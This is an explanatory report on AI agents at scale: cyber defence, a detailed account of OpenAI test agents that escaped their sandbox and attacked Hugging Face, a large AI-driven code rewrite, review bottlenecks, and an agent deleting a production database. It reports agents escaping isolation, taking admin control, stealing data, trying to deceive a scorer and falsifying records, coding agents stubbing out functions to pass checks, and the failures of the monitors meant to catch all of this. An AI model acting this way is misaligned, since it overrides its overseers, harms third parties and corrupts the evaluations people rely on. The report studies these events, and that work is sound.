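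Acting on a live system is harder to automate. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that the obstacle is more organisational than technical. Attackers don't care if their agents break a victim's systems, but defenders have to answer for an agent that shuts down the wrong server, which may stop a hospital from admitting patients or a shop from taking payments. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, Chismon calls this an "inconvenient truth" because it implies that attacks will speed up while automated defence struggles to keep up. Automatic filters against worms raised the same difficulty in 2003.

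Chismon proposes ranking defensive actions by how much harm a mistake would do and automating the safest ones first. Those actions often only advise a person, so the defence still has to wait for her to respond. To let a program act alone, an organisation would need proof that the action is low-risk. For example, before letting an agent close an unused connection, the organisation would need to show that it knows every route its customers use. He wants research into whether AI can provide this proof by analysing traffic records or the software itself.

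An article in Eurasia Review proposes a way around some of these problems. In its hypothetical example, a German manufacturer hires a software vendor to organise one customer's engineering drawings. Overnight, the vendor's account reads thousands of files, as the job requires, and then requests a single drawing that belongs to another customer. A monitor that checks for unusual volume would not flag one more file. A storage system configured with the limits of the assignment can refuse the request at once, without determining whether the vendor made a mistake, lost its password or was using an AI agent. This works however fast the requests arrive and does not interrupt legitimate work.

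This is a strong argument for narrow permissions, but it depends on somebody having set the limits correctly. If a stolen password carries broad rights, the system will treat the thief's requests as authorised. An attacker who takes full control of the system that enforces the limits, as one did with DIVD's helpdesk server, can ignore them, so separate barriers between systems are still necessary.

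The NCSC's other advice fits the formula for a fixed number of agents, H = N × r × T. A cap on requests from each account lowers r. An attacker can get around the cap by opening more accounts, so the agency also recommends slowing new registrations, which limits N. Taking services off the public internet reduces the reach R. None of these measures requires a defender to be faster than an agent, and most predate agents by many years.

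Poorer organisations may struggle to do even this. The NCSC expects the best-funded organisations to gain most from using AI in defence, and those with old systems and small budgets to become more attractive targets. The British government has promised £60 million for the first phase of a national Cyber Shield, a system of defensive agents, and £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses across critical infrastructure and the wider economy. Chismon warned organisations not to wait for such systems to protect them.

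Faster repair can also increase the risk of faulty updates. techUK argues that finding and fixing flaws by hand cannot keep pace with machines that discover them, so owners will be under pressure to install updates sooner and with less testing. The faulty file that CrowdStrike released in July 2024 was itself a security update. A staggered release would have caught the fault early, but it would also have left most customers without the new protection for longer. That delay becomes more dangerous as attackers get faster at exploiting newly published flaws.

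## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, about 700 agents run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, took part in an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could hack, in an environment meant to keep them off the open internet. They got out and searched Hugging Face's systems for ways to cheat on the test. Unlike the agents used in the autumn 2026 attacks, they had not been given targets to break into.

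Most of the detail comes from two investigations. OpenAI conducted one and published a technical report on it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents' records at OpenAI's offices for the other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control.

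### Impossible tasks and a check that did not exist

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working break-in. Each task names a program and a flaw in it. The agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a piece of data called a flag, which proves it got in.

OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. It wanted to measure the most its models could do before deciding what safeguards they needed, and refusals would have hidden how well they could hack. That left isolation as the main protection. Each agent ran in a sandbox, a computing environment separated from other systems, without a direct internet connection. All the agents could install software from the same internal store, called Artifactory.

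Some of the tasks had no solution. The test's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be broken into with the specified flaw. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent) had never been solved by any model. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

An agent stops when it solves its task, so one with an impossible task keeps going until its computing budget runs out. OpenAI had given some agents enough computing to run for several days. It had also trained the main model, an experimental one for internal research, to be highly persistent. Agents were more likely to end up sharing messages with each other when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning.

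Training had sometimes rewarded cheating too. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a hidden program by testing how it responded to different inputs. The agent found a way to access the program itself, copied it and received a reward. In a later review, OpenAI found that this sort of behaviour became more common over the training runs that produced the model.

During the July test, agents worked out within hours how to produce the correct flag for any task. They held back from submitting the flags because they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic scorer would read their records and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. Hundreds of them spent days trying to deceive the scorer. OpenAI had not included that check, so according to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have had perfect scores by submitting the flags.

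The agents became interested in Hugging Face because of this mistake. They hoped its systems held records of earlier test runs or other clues to how the scoring worked. Of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined, 97 cited information about the scorer as a reason, and 89 mentioned solutions or other agents' records. The exact counts are doubtful because an AI model sorted these reasons and the investigators had no time to check its work closely, but the agents' own messages also show a preoccupation with the scorer.

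### What the agents did and what people knew

On 12 May, two months before the attack, an agent in a training run needed a file that was missing from its task. It left a note in the software store asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found the note and added their own. OpenAI had given them all the same password for the store, so they did not have to break into anything to do this.

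| Date in 2026 | The agents | The people |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Leave notes for one another in the software store | No response reported |
| 26 May | Reach the internet through the store | Around this time, an OpenAI team sees message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gain administrator control of the store | An alert leads OpenAI staff to the test; on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
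| 4–7 July | Overload the store, which fails on 4 July | OpenAI finds the break-in, rebuilds the store and resumes tests on 7 July |
| 8 July | Reach the internet again and start new message boards | No response reported |
| 10 July | Find working passwords for Hugging Face accounts on the internet | No response reported |
| 11 July | Obtain confidential data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC; run a first command on one at 16:07 | No response reported |
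| 12 July | Hold administrator-level access to several groups of servers | No response reported |
| 13 July | Lose access | Hugging Face locks them out |
| 16–17 July | Continue to run at OpenAI | Hugging Face discloses the attack; OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its data is safe |
| 19 July | Gain control of part of OpenAI's research systems | An alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | Lose the test and much of their network access | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and stops the test |

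In early July, OpenAI repaired the system by withdrawing the shared password from new runs, blocking the route agents had used to become administrators, and moving to a fresh copy of the store, which erased the old messages. The fresh copy went into service early on 6 July. By just after midnight on 8 July, about 47 hours later, agents had reached the internet again by a different route, although the tests had not been running for much of that time. That afternoon, the agents were leaving one another messages by a different method.

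OpenAI had trained the main model while the earlier message board and internet access existed. OpenAI says this probably made using the store for messages more obvious to agents in the July test. The repair closed particular holes, but the agents still had impossible tasks, large budgets and a tendency to search for new holes.

The agents gained administrator-level access across several groups of servers less than 13 hours after one of them ran its first command on a Hugging Face server. They ran commands on 41 of the machines that process datasets and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had changed public models or datasets.

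Thirteen hours is much longer than Slammer's ten minutes or even Knight's 45. An organisation that took 30 minutes to respond, as in the earlier example of the deleted accounts, could have intervened many times. But the attack came on a Saturday, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists among its later improvements an alarm that reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week. The old arrangements were probably slower at weekends.

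### From tens of thousands of agents to 700

OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents from 7 July. Roughly 1,200 used the main message board between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July, and about 700 of those took part in the attack. Assuming OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, at most about 6 per cent used the board and 3.5 per cent took part in the attack. Most did neither, probably because many had tasks they could solve or stopped before they found the board.

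Agents that found the board behaved much more alike. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 that had been on it for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90 per cent of these quickly joined in. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of the experimental research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

The agents' common design explains part of this, but the timing suggests that they also influenced one another. Participation stood at about 20 per cent until one agent confirmed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server, and then rose rapidly. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its instructions, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Correlated failure, as defined earlier, does not require communication, but here the agents' messages seem to have spread a failure that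 their shared design had made likely.

A search of roughly 1,300 records found only three to six agents that considered reporting the others' actions to a person, and none that tried. Some reasoned that reporting was not part of their task or that they had no way to do it. A few showed other restraint. One refused to join the attack, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, because it thought the owner would not want to be contacted. A scheme involving 700 people would probably fail because somebody would tell a manager, but a company can't rely on that when most of the participants are copies of one model.

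The agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in five days, or about one every six seconds. A person who spent ten seconds on each would have needed nearly five weeks of full-time work. Hugging Face later counted about 17,600 recorded actions against it between 9 and 13 July, according to Schneier's (2026) *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. On the busiest day, 11 July, there were 7,677, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. That is an average of one every 11 seconds for the whole group, no faster than the single hypothetical agent that deleted an account every ten seconds. The true rate was higher, because Hugging Face could recover only some of the actions. Still, the agents don't seem to have got in through speed alone.

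The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and received around 1,300 records of individual agents' work, many of them millions of tokens long. They had time to read only a small part themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. The agents' analysis used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI.

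The analysis agents missed data, reported differences that did not exist and often took the side of the agents they were studying. The investigators saw no sign that the analysis agents had lied, but could not rule it out. The records also lacked a time for each action, so the investigators reconstructed the times and checked their method against 20 exact times. Agents had falsified small parts of at least 96 records, about 7 per cent of the total.

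OpenAI set the period for the investigation, which ended on 13 July, and could remove confidential material before publication. The investigators admitted that they had weighed the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in. Their main counts are still fairly reliable. They had a copy of the message board, and after tracing a random sample of 100 messages, they concluded that well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity came from agents whose records they held. Their accounts of what particular agents intended are less reliable.

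### What the group could do that one agent could not

The agent that started the main board had spent hours on its task and concluded it was impossible. It then posted a request for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Many had the same difficulty, and some had exactly the same task.

About ten hours after the first message, another agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger computing budget. The founder sent it a file of notes, so the new agent did not have to repeat the founder's work. An agent's knowledge normally goes unused after its run ends, but the board let the next agent build on it.

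The newcomer became the main organiser. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of those on the board while it was active, and the recipients often divided the work further. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to it. Some agents looked for a way to replace the target programs with easier ones, some worked on falsifying records, and others studied the scorer.

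The attack on Hugging Face began as a side project. The founder had asked whether anybody had a Hugging Face password, and on 10 July another agent found and posted working ones. Early the next day, the same agent read confidential files on a Hugging Face server. A second agent repeated the method and published it, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to use it or look for a better one. A third agent ran the first command that afternoon, then helped assign the others to separate parts of Hugging Face's systems.

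Running many agents helps with this kind of search because only one has to succeed. Suppose each agent has a 1 per cent chance of finding a way in during a day. A lone agent will probably fail, but among 500 agents working independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99 per cent. If that agent posts its method, the other 499 can use it. Parallel work also helped the agents in their later attack on OpenAI's own systems. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, a summary of OpenAI's talk at a security conference, Willison (2026) reports that the agents used their "concurrency and parallelism" to move quickly while they shared passwords and techniques on the board.

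Some agents also ran experiments that could ruin their own chances. An agent normally couldn't learn how the scorer worked, because the scorer ran only after the agent had submitted its answer and stopped. The board allowed an agent near the end of its budget to arrange for information to reach the others after it stopped. Many attempts failed, but on 11 July, after several other agents had helped prepare the experiment, one agent's final submission revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer.

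In another experiment, an agent tried to force its own environment to restart and never reported back. Within ten minutes, other agents had warned the rest not to repeat the test. The group lost one member but ruled out a method, which an agent working alone could not have done because its run would have ended.

The organiser told some agents to recruit others for these experiments, and the recruiters were sometimes insistent. They looked for agents that had little budget left or thought they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the correct flag. One agent with a very large budget hesitated to give it up, then wrote "Sacrifice rational" after deciding that its own chances were probably close to zero.

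This apparent loyalty may have a simpler explanation. OpenAI had trained the model to work with other agents, and an agent that expected to fail had little to lose by its own estimate. For safeguard design, the result matters more than the motive, because a rule that penalizes the agent that cheats will not restrain a group in which some members accept the penalty for the others.

How much the agents gained from working as a group is less certain. Wijk and colleagues judged that even very long-lived agents of similar ability probably could not have reached several of these milestones alone, and for the scorer experiments this is almost true by definition. The break-in is a weaker example, because one agent found both the passwords and the first way to read files, and another ran the first command. Perhaps a single agent with enough time could have done all of it. The group was likely to succeed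 sooner and more likely to succeed at all, and it explored the servers far more widely once the first agents were in.

### Duplicated work and conflicts

The group worked inefficiently. Its main organiser complained of "too many duplicate efforts" soon after starting to assign work. The founder of the main message board apparently did not know that agents had set up another one about five hours earlier. Two agents separately invented personal mailboxes, and nobody used the first.

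The agents developed rules under which an agent could claim ownership of a piece of work, ask others to hold off, or veto a risky step. In one case, an agent responsible for a shared file went silent and the file disappeared. Another agent looked up what the group had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, waited for objections and restored the file. The original owner later thanked it.

Other agents followed the rules only in form. One proposed a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when nobody responded in that time. Another found that someone had changed a shared file despite the agent's request to hold, so that a scheduled job would run the wrong program.

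Anyone could post under any name. On 13 July, an agent admitted it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted action. Some agents then began signing important messages cryptographically, which lets a reader check that two messages came from the same author. At least 19 agents published keys for this and together sent 429 signed messages. At least one recipient seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

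Errors could also spread through the group. When some agents' environments restarted without warning, other agents saw patterns in a handful of cases and predicted when the next restart would happen. The predictions were wrong, but they led some agents to rush their experiments. The group never found a general way to fool the imagined scorer during the five days. The investigators couldn't say how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

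These conflicts partly counter the worry that copies of a model will automatically act as one. The agents were nearly all the same model and were mostly working toward the same result, yet they still interfered with one another. They also corrected some of the problems within hours, without anyone telling them how. According to the reconstructed times, the signatures came less than an hour and a half after the reported impersonation.

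### Why the attack faded

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped simultaneously. All 11 agents that the analysis identified as the most important coordinators of the attack had stopped by early that day. The investigators do not know why, but an outside process probably ended the runs before their budgets ran out, because so many agents stopped together and their messages showed no sign that they expected it.

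The attack had also produced little of use. The agents had searched for the scorer, other agents' records and any link between Hugging Face's servers and the test. The organiser seems to have lost interest when other agents found no link. According to noze, Hugging Face's count of actions fell from 7,677 on 11 July to 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July. The company locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

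Hugging Face stopped the attack about 46 hours after the first command on its servers. By then, most of the agents were no longer active. OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were involved, so it cannot have ended the runs to protect Hugging Face. No one has explained the event that caused the largest drop in the number of active agents.

The remaining agents turned back to OpenAI's own systems and regained administrator control of the software store on 13 July. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model used material the earlier ones had left there to become administrators again, without needing to have been on the board with them. Agents can help later agents as well as those running at the same time, so ending every run from one week does not undo what those runs left behind.

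### Recognising the problem took longest

People at OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face, and the dates show they had time to act. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, the monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using the software store as a message board and as a route to other systems. They then decided that the test could continue.

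On 5 July, staff learned that agents had taken administrator control of the store. This time, staff took the store offline and revoked the agents' access within the day. But OpenAI's incident response leaders did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. The company treated the event as a break-in through a software flaw, fixed the flaw and restarted the tests. That would be a reasonable response to an ordinary break-in, but it was not enough here because the intruders were agents in OpenAI's own tests, and agents would pursue the same aims when the tests restarted.

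Ten days later, OpenAI still had not connected its agents to the break-in. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer. It learned that its agents were responsible on 20 July, after its staff found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of the passwords because its attacker had used them.

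OpenAI acted quickly once it understood what was happening. In the first hours of 20 July, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 sections of the store that the agents had used for messages. They blocked the test the same day, 23 days after the alert on 27 June. This final step took less than a day, so a faster kill switch could have shortened the response by less than a day.

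Some parts of the shutdown were slower. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the model's family, but on 29 July it found and shut down another version. A company that runs models in many places may need days to find all the copies.

Hugging Face recognised its problem sooner. Its monitoring, which uses a language model to separate important signals from routine ones, flagged the break-in. When staff asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack records, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. Staff had to switch to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and run it on their own computers. OpenAI's agents had been working with such safeguards turned off.

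OpenAI has since extended its automatic monitoring of agents' written reasoning to tests and training. It says the extended system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI made that judgement already knowing what to look for. Staff might also have let the test continue, as they did after the alert on 27 June.

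To address this, OpenAI also now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. In June, the test went on unless someone made the case for stopping it. Roughly 11 and a half hours passed between the agents' first access to confidential files and their first command on a server, so even a response that took an hour on 11 July would have prevented most of what followed.

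### A rare accident or a warning

OpenAI describes the incident as a "rare and unexpected confluence of events" that combined impossible tasks, a very persistent model, and messages from other agents that drew it away from its goal. The test also lacked the safeguards OpenAI applies to its products. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that adding its products' instructions and software could make agents more than a hundred times less likely to attack outside systems during ExploitGym. A separate model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in the runs OpenAI tested.

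These are good reasons not to expect ordinary users' agents to behave the same way. They are less reassuring about tests and training, where OpenAI runs the most agents and sometimes has to remove safeguards. The company admits that it cannot easily ensure that every training task has a solution. It also deliberately made the model persistent because that is useful. Agents had been leaving one another messages since May, and continued to do so after the message store was completely replaced.

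The report by Cotra, Wijk and Greenblatt gives further reason to treat the incident as a warning. Their investigation did not cover whether it was part of a broader pattern, but several OpenAI researchers told them that the models involved had generally tended to set up unauthorised message boards, and they note that other companies' agents have done so too. The exact route from an impossible task to Hugging Face's servers may never recur, but the behaviour that led there had already continued after one attempt to fix it.

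Running many agents also makes rare behaviour likely to appear. If one agent in 20,000 starts a message board, a company that runs 20,000 agents in a test should expect about one board. A hundredfold reduction would have left about seven of the 700 attackers. Those seven would probably have organised far less, since so many of the 700 joined because others had, but one of them could still have found the passwords.

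Outside specialists saw little new in the individual steps. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* identifies the attacker's speed and autonomy as new, and recommends old remedies such as isolating systems and limiting what each account can do. Those remedies would have helped, but the piece leaves out the coordination between agents. That part of the incident has the fewest precedents among earlier fast systems; the 75,000 copies of the Slammer worm, for example, did not communicate with each other.

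OpenAI expects criminals and hostile states to build such groups deliberately. Their agents would probably be harder to remove than the July agents, which stopped pursuing Hugging Face partly because it had nothing that would improve their test scores. An attacker who wanted Hugging Face's data would have had a strong reason to start new copies on 12 July.

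## Coding agents that produce more than people can review

AI agents can also produce more than people can check, even when they attack nobody and follow their instructions. In most software teams, a colleague reads each change before it becomes part of the program. This practice, called code review, only works if people can read code about as fast as others write it. Researchers have measured output beyond anyone's capacity to review better than the other three senses of scale distinguished at the start, mostly in software.

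### Moving Bun to another language in 11 days

Bun runs JavaScript programs, and developers download it more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers must themselves release memory the program no longer needs. Mistakes in doing so had caused many of Bun's crashes. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many of these mistakes before the program can run. But Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner thought translating them by hand would take three engineers about a year.

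In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how agents running Anthropic's Claude did the rewrite in 11 days in May 2026, in about 50 automated workflows that he supervised. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he had an interest in the project looking good.

He spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried them on three of the 1,448 files. When he started on the rest, the agents began interfering with one another within two minutes. They shared one copy of the code, and some ran commands that set aside or discarded unfinished work. He banned those commands, split the agents into four groups of 16, and gave each group its own copy. At their fastest, the 64 agents together wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, or about 20 each.

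The finished change added just over a million lines. At 500 lines an hour, one reviewer would need about 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work, to read it. Reading it all would therefore have delayed Bun as long as translating it by hand.

Sumner relied mainly on tests instead. Bun's existing tests were written in a third language, so they could run on both versions. They made more than a million individual checks on each main operating system. The agents worked through about 16,000 compiler errors and then the failing tests. Sumner merged the new code after every test had passed and he had confirmed that the tests were really running.

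Other copies of Claude did most of the code review. Two reviewing agents examined each change without seeing the writer's reasoning, with instructions to find reasons it was wrong. In the trial run, they also compared each new file with the original. They caught errors that the compiler had accepted, including one that would have freed the same memory twice.

Sumner read a lot of the code himself and checked whether the reviewing agents were catching discrepancies. When a mistake kept recurring, he changed the instructions instead of correcting each case. For example, some agents got the code to compile by replacing faulty functions with empty ones and wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

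These checks suit a translation unusually well because the old program shows what the new one should do. A new feature has no such reference, and its tests may contain the same misunderstanding as its code. The reviewers were also copies of the model that wrote the code. Two reviewers that each miss one error in ten will both miss one in a hundred if their misses are independent, but could both miss as many as one in ten if they tend to miss the same errors.

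### What came to light afterwards

By July, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the translation had introduced, and he says the team fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line that checked for errors also did some necessary work. Zig always ran the line, but Rust left it out of the version for users, so the fault did not appear in the debugging version. In another case, an agent left in a temporary value, although a comment beside it said it was a stand-in. The value cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

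Nineteen faults in a million lines is impressive, especially since the new version also fixed 128 old bugs. The count includes only faults found by then, but the code was already in wide use. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, found it running inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and called the project an "extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering".

The stable version came out on 20 August (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026, *Bun 1.4*), 98 days after Sumner merged the translation. This was almost nine times as long as the translation had taken. The release also contained many new features and other repairs, so checking the translation accounts for only part of the delay. Sumner (2026) announced a later release in *Bun v1.4.3* on 10 October. It fixed another 166 issues, some of which may date from the rewrite.

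Shortly before the August release, the developer Tero Piirainen complained in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* about repeatedly missed release dates and counted more than 5,000 proposed changes waiting for a decision. In the previous month, Bun's main coding bot had made 15,800 changes and Sumner 790. Piirainen also argued that the new code still switched off too many of Rust's memory protections. Sumner said about 4 per cent of the code was in sections with protections switched off, which weakens the case for the rewrite, though most of it still holds.

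Some developers responded by continuing the Zig version. OpenNET's *Представлены Buz и Cruller*, a Russian news report, describes two such projects. The founder of one, Buz, opposes using AI but plans to use it to clean up the old code, some of which AI had also written. He considers it unrealistic for people to sort through about 600,000 lines by hand.

### A company that doubled its output

Bun is one project with an unusually thorough set of tests. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026 and examined 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues can review before merging. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of changes each engineer merged within a year.

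The average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold rise. To estimate how much of this came from AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting it, then adjusted for the change among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. For example, if a developer went from 20 pull requests to 30 while those colleagues went from 20 to 24, they would attribute a 25 per cent rise to AI, not 50. Their main estimate was that AI use at its April 2026 level raised output 1.46-fold. The exact figure is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how heavily to use it, and two alternative methods found smaller effects that were not statistically significant at the usual level.

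The company's reviewers had to handle the extra pull requests, whatever caused them. The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Typical (median) size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
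| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

The share of pull requests without any human review rose from 11 to 32 per cent while the total tripled, so the number without human review rose roughly ninefold. People commented on more pull requests than before, but on a much smaller share of them, and most of the extra reviews were approvals without a comment.

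He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell six percentage points. They also note that it is a weak measure of quality when review has become more lenient. The share of changes that undo earlier ones is a better measure, and it fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The automated reviewers may therefore have worked well, or the faults may take longer to appear. The evidence makes a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, but it does not cover undiscovered faults or code that will be hard to maintain.

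Data from public projects also suggest, though less clearly, that changes get less review as automation increases. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations and found that people reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes without traceable AI use. The rate for people who run fleets of agents fell below 30 per cent, or to about 40 per cent in projects active throughout the period. But that group's rate was only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before it had agents, so agents explain only part of the gap. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source changes made by a person working with AI closed without explicit review, and that less established contributors got less scrutiny than core members.

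By contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that changes from four of the five agents it studied drew more comments than changes from humans. This may mean that reviewers were paying closer attention, but bots can inflate comment counts. At the company that He and colleagues studied, review bots wrote about half of all comments.

### Much more code but few more releases

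If reviewers don't relax their standards, unfinished work piles up instead. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. They measured coding activity by commits, the small steps in which programmers save their work. Tools that complete a line of code raised commits by 40 per cent. Adding agents that work alongside a developer brought the total rise to 140 per cent, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180 per cent.

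Releases of finished software rose far less, by 20 per cent, according to LeadDev, a publication for software managers. The researchers also found a moderate rise in the number of new apps across four app marketplaces but no rise in total use.

They explain this by human bottlenecks later in the process, such as review and testing. Their estimate of how easily AI can replace human effort, called the elasticity of substitution, is 0.25, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. A standard formula shows what this implies if the two count equally:

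**Y = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)**

Y is finished output, A is the AI's work and H is people's work, and all three start at 1. If A rises by 180 per cent to 2.8 and H stays the same, Y rises by only 24 per cent. Even unlimited AI work would raise Y by at most 26 per cent. The equal weights are only an illustration, but the example shows why adding agents soon adds little if people still have to do the rest.

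The review bottleneck also protects users somewhat, because code can't harm them while it waits for review. A company can remove the bottleneck by hiring more reviewers, automating review or accepting less review, and the last two are much cheaper.

### Thirty thousand agents at Anthropic

Human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, The Decoder reports. In September 2026, the company said that its most-used internal platform had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time in August. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an automated monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out. The monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion agent decisions that Anthropic analysed from August, or roughly 21,000 in all.

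Spending ten seconds on each decision would have occupied about 16,000 people full-time for the month. Instead, a second automated system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of the most serious cases. They can study 50 cases carefully, but they depend on the automated systems to find the right ones. This is a weakness because the AI models that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack missed data and often produced assessments that favored the agents they were examining.

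All these figures come from Anthropic. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the company plans to bring in outside evaluators to verify its safety practices.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

Large numbers of agents strain review even when each works well, but a single agent can cause a disaster with one command. PocketOS is a small company that makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's test environment, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. The agent ran into a problem with a password or similar credential and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume that held the live customer database at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

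PocketOS founder Jer Crane says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the deletion took nine seconds, and the press reports seem to take the figure from him. He also published what he called the agent's confession, a list of the safety rules it had broken. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but the rest of his account doesn't depend on it. The agent had found an access token with broader powers than the company realised. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* explains that Railway allowed one command to delete a volume without confirmation and kept the backups on the same volume.

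PocketOS seems to have got its data back, but it was lucky that its provider, Railway, could help. The company first rebuilt what it could by hand. Railway's chief executive then helped restore the data within an hour of joining the public discussion, according to ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026), which says restoring the business took 30 hours. A news brief reproduced in techyes' *PocketOS maker says an AI agent deleted our production database* (2026) also reports that the data was eventually recovered. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists "significant data loss", but an AI model wrote that summary within days of the incident.

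PocketOS needed a token with narrower powers, backups stored elsewhere, or a waiting period before any deletion became permanent. A one-day wait would have given people time to notice the mistake and reverse it. Limiting the number of agents or their rate of action would not have helped, because one agent did the damage with a single command. The hypothetical agent that deleted a customer account every ten seconds would have taken days to do as much damage.

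A single agent can make an irreversible mistake, but such a mistake becomes more likely as agents do more tasks. Suppose one task in 100,000 ends with an agent deleting something vital. A company that gives its agents ten tasks a day would have such an accident once every 27 years on average, while one that gives them 30,000 a day would have one about every three days.

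## Trading halts, kill switches and speed limits for AI agents

Nobody at PocketOS could have stopped a deletion that took nine seconds. An action that fast can only be stopped automatically. American stock exchanges have used automatic trading halts, called circuit breakers, since the late 1980s. Their experience shows how these halts can work and how they can cause trouble even when they operate as designed.

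### The limit up-limit down rule

During the flash crash, the E-Mini's price steadied after a five-second automatic pause. American exchanges then tried out pauses for individual shares and later replaced them with a rule called limit up-limit down. The SEC approved the rule as a trial in May 2012 and made it permanent in April 2019, according to the exchanges' LULD Plan website. It covers nearly all listed shares and exchange-traded funds during the normal trading day, and it works in four steps:

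1. Two central data services average the prices at which a share traded over the previous five minutes. This average is the reference price. They update it only when it would change by at least 1 per cent, and no sooner than 30 seconds after the last update.
2. They set a band around the reference price. For large companies' shares priced above $3, the band is 5 per cent on each side, so a share with a reference price of $25 can trade only between $23.75 and $26.25. For most other shares above $3 it is 10 per cent.
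3. If the lowest price that any seller will accept falls to $23.75, the share enters a "limit state". Trading returns to normal if buyers take everything on offer at that price within 15 seconds, or if the sellers withdraw.
4. If neither happens, the exchange that lists the share declares a five-minute pause, which applies on every exchange. It can extend the pause by another five minutes.

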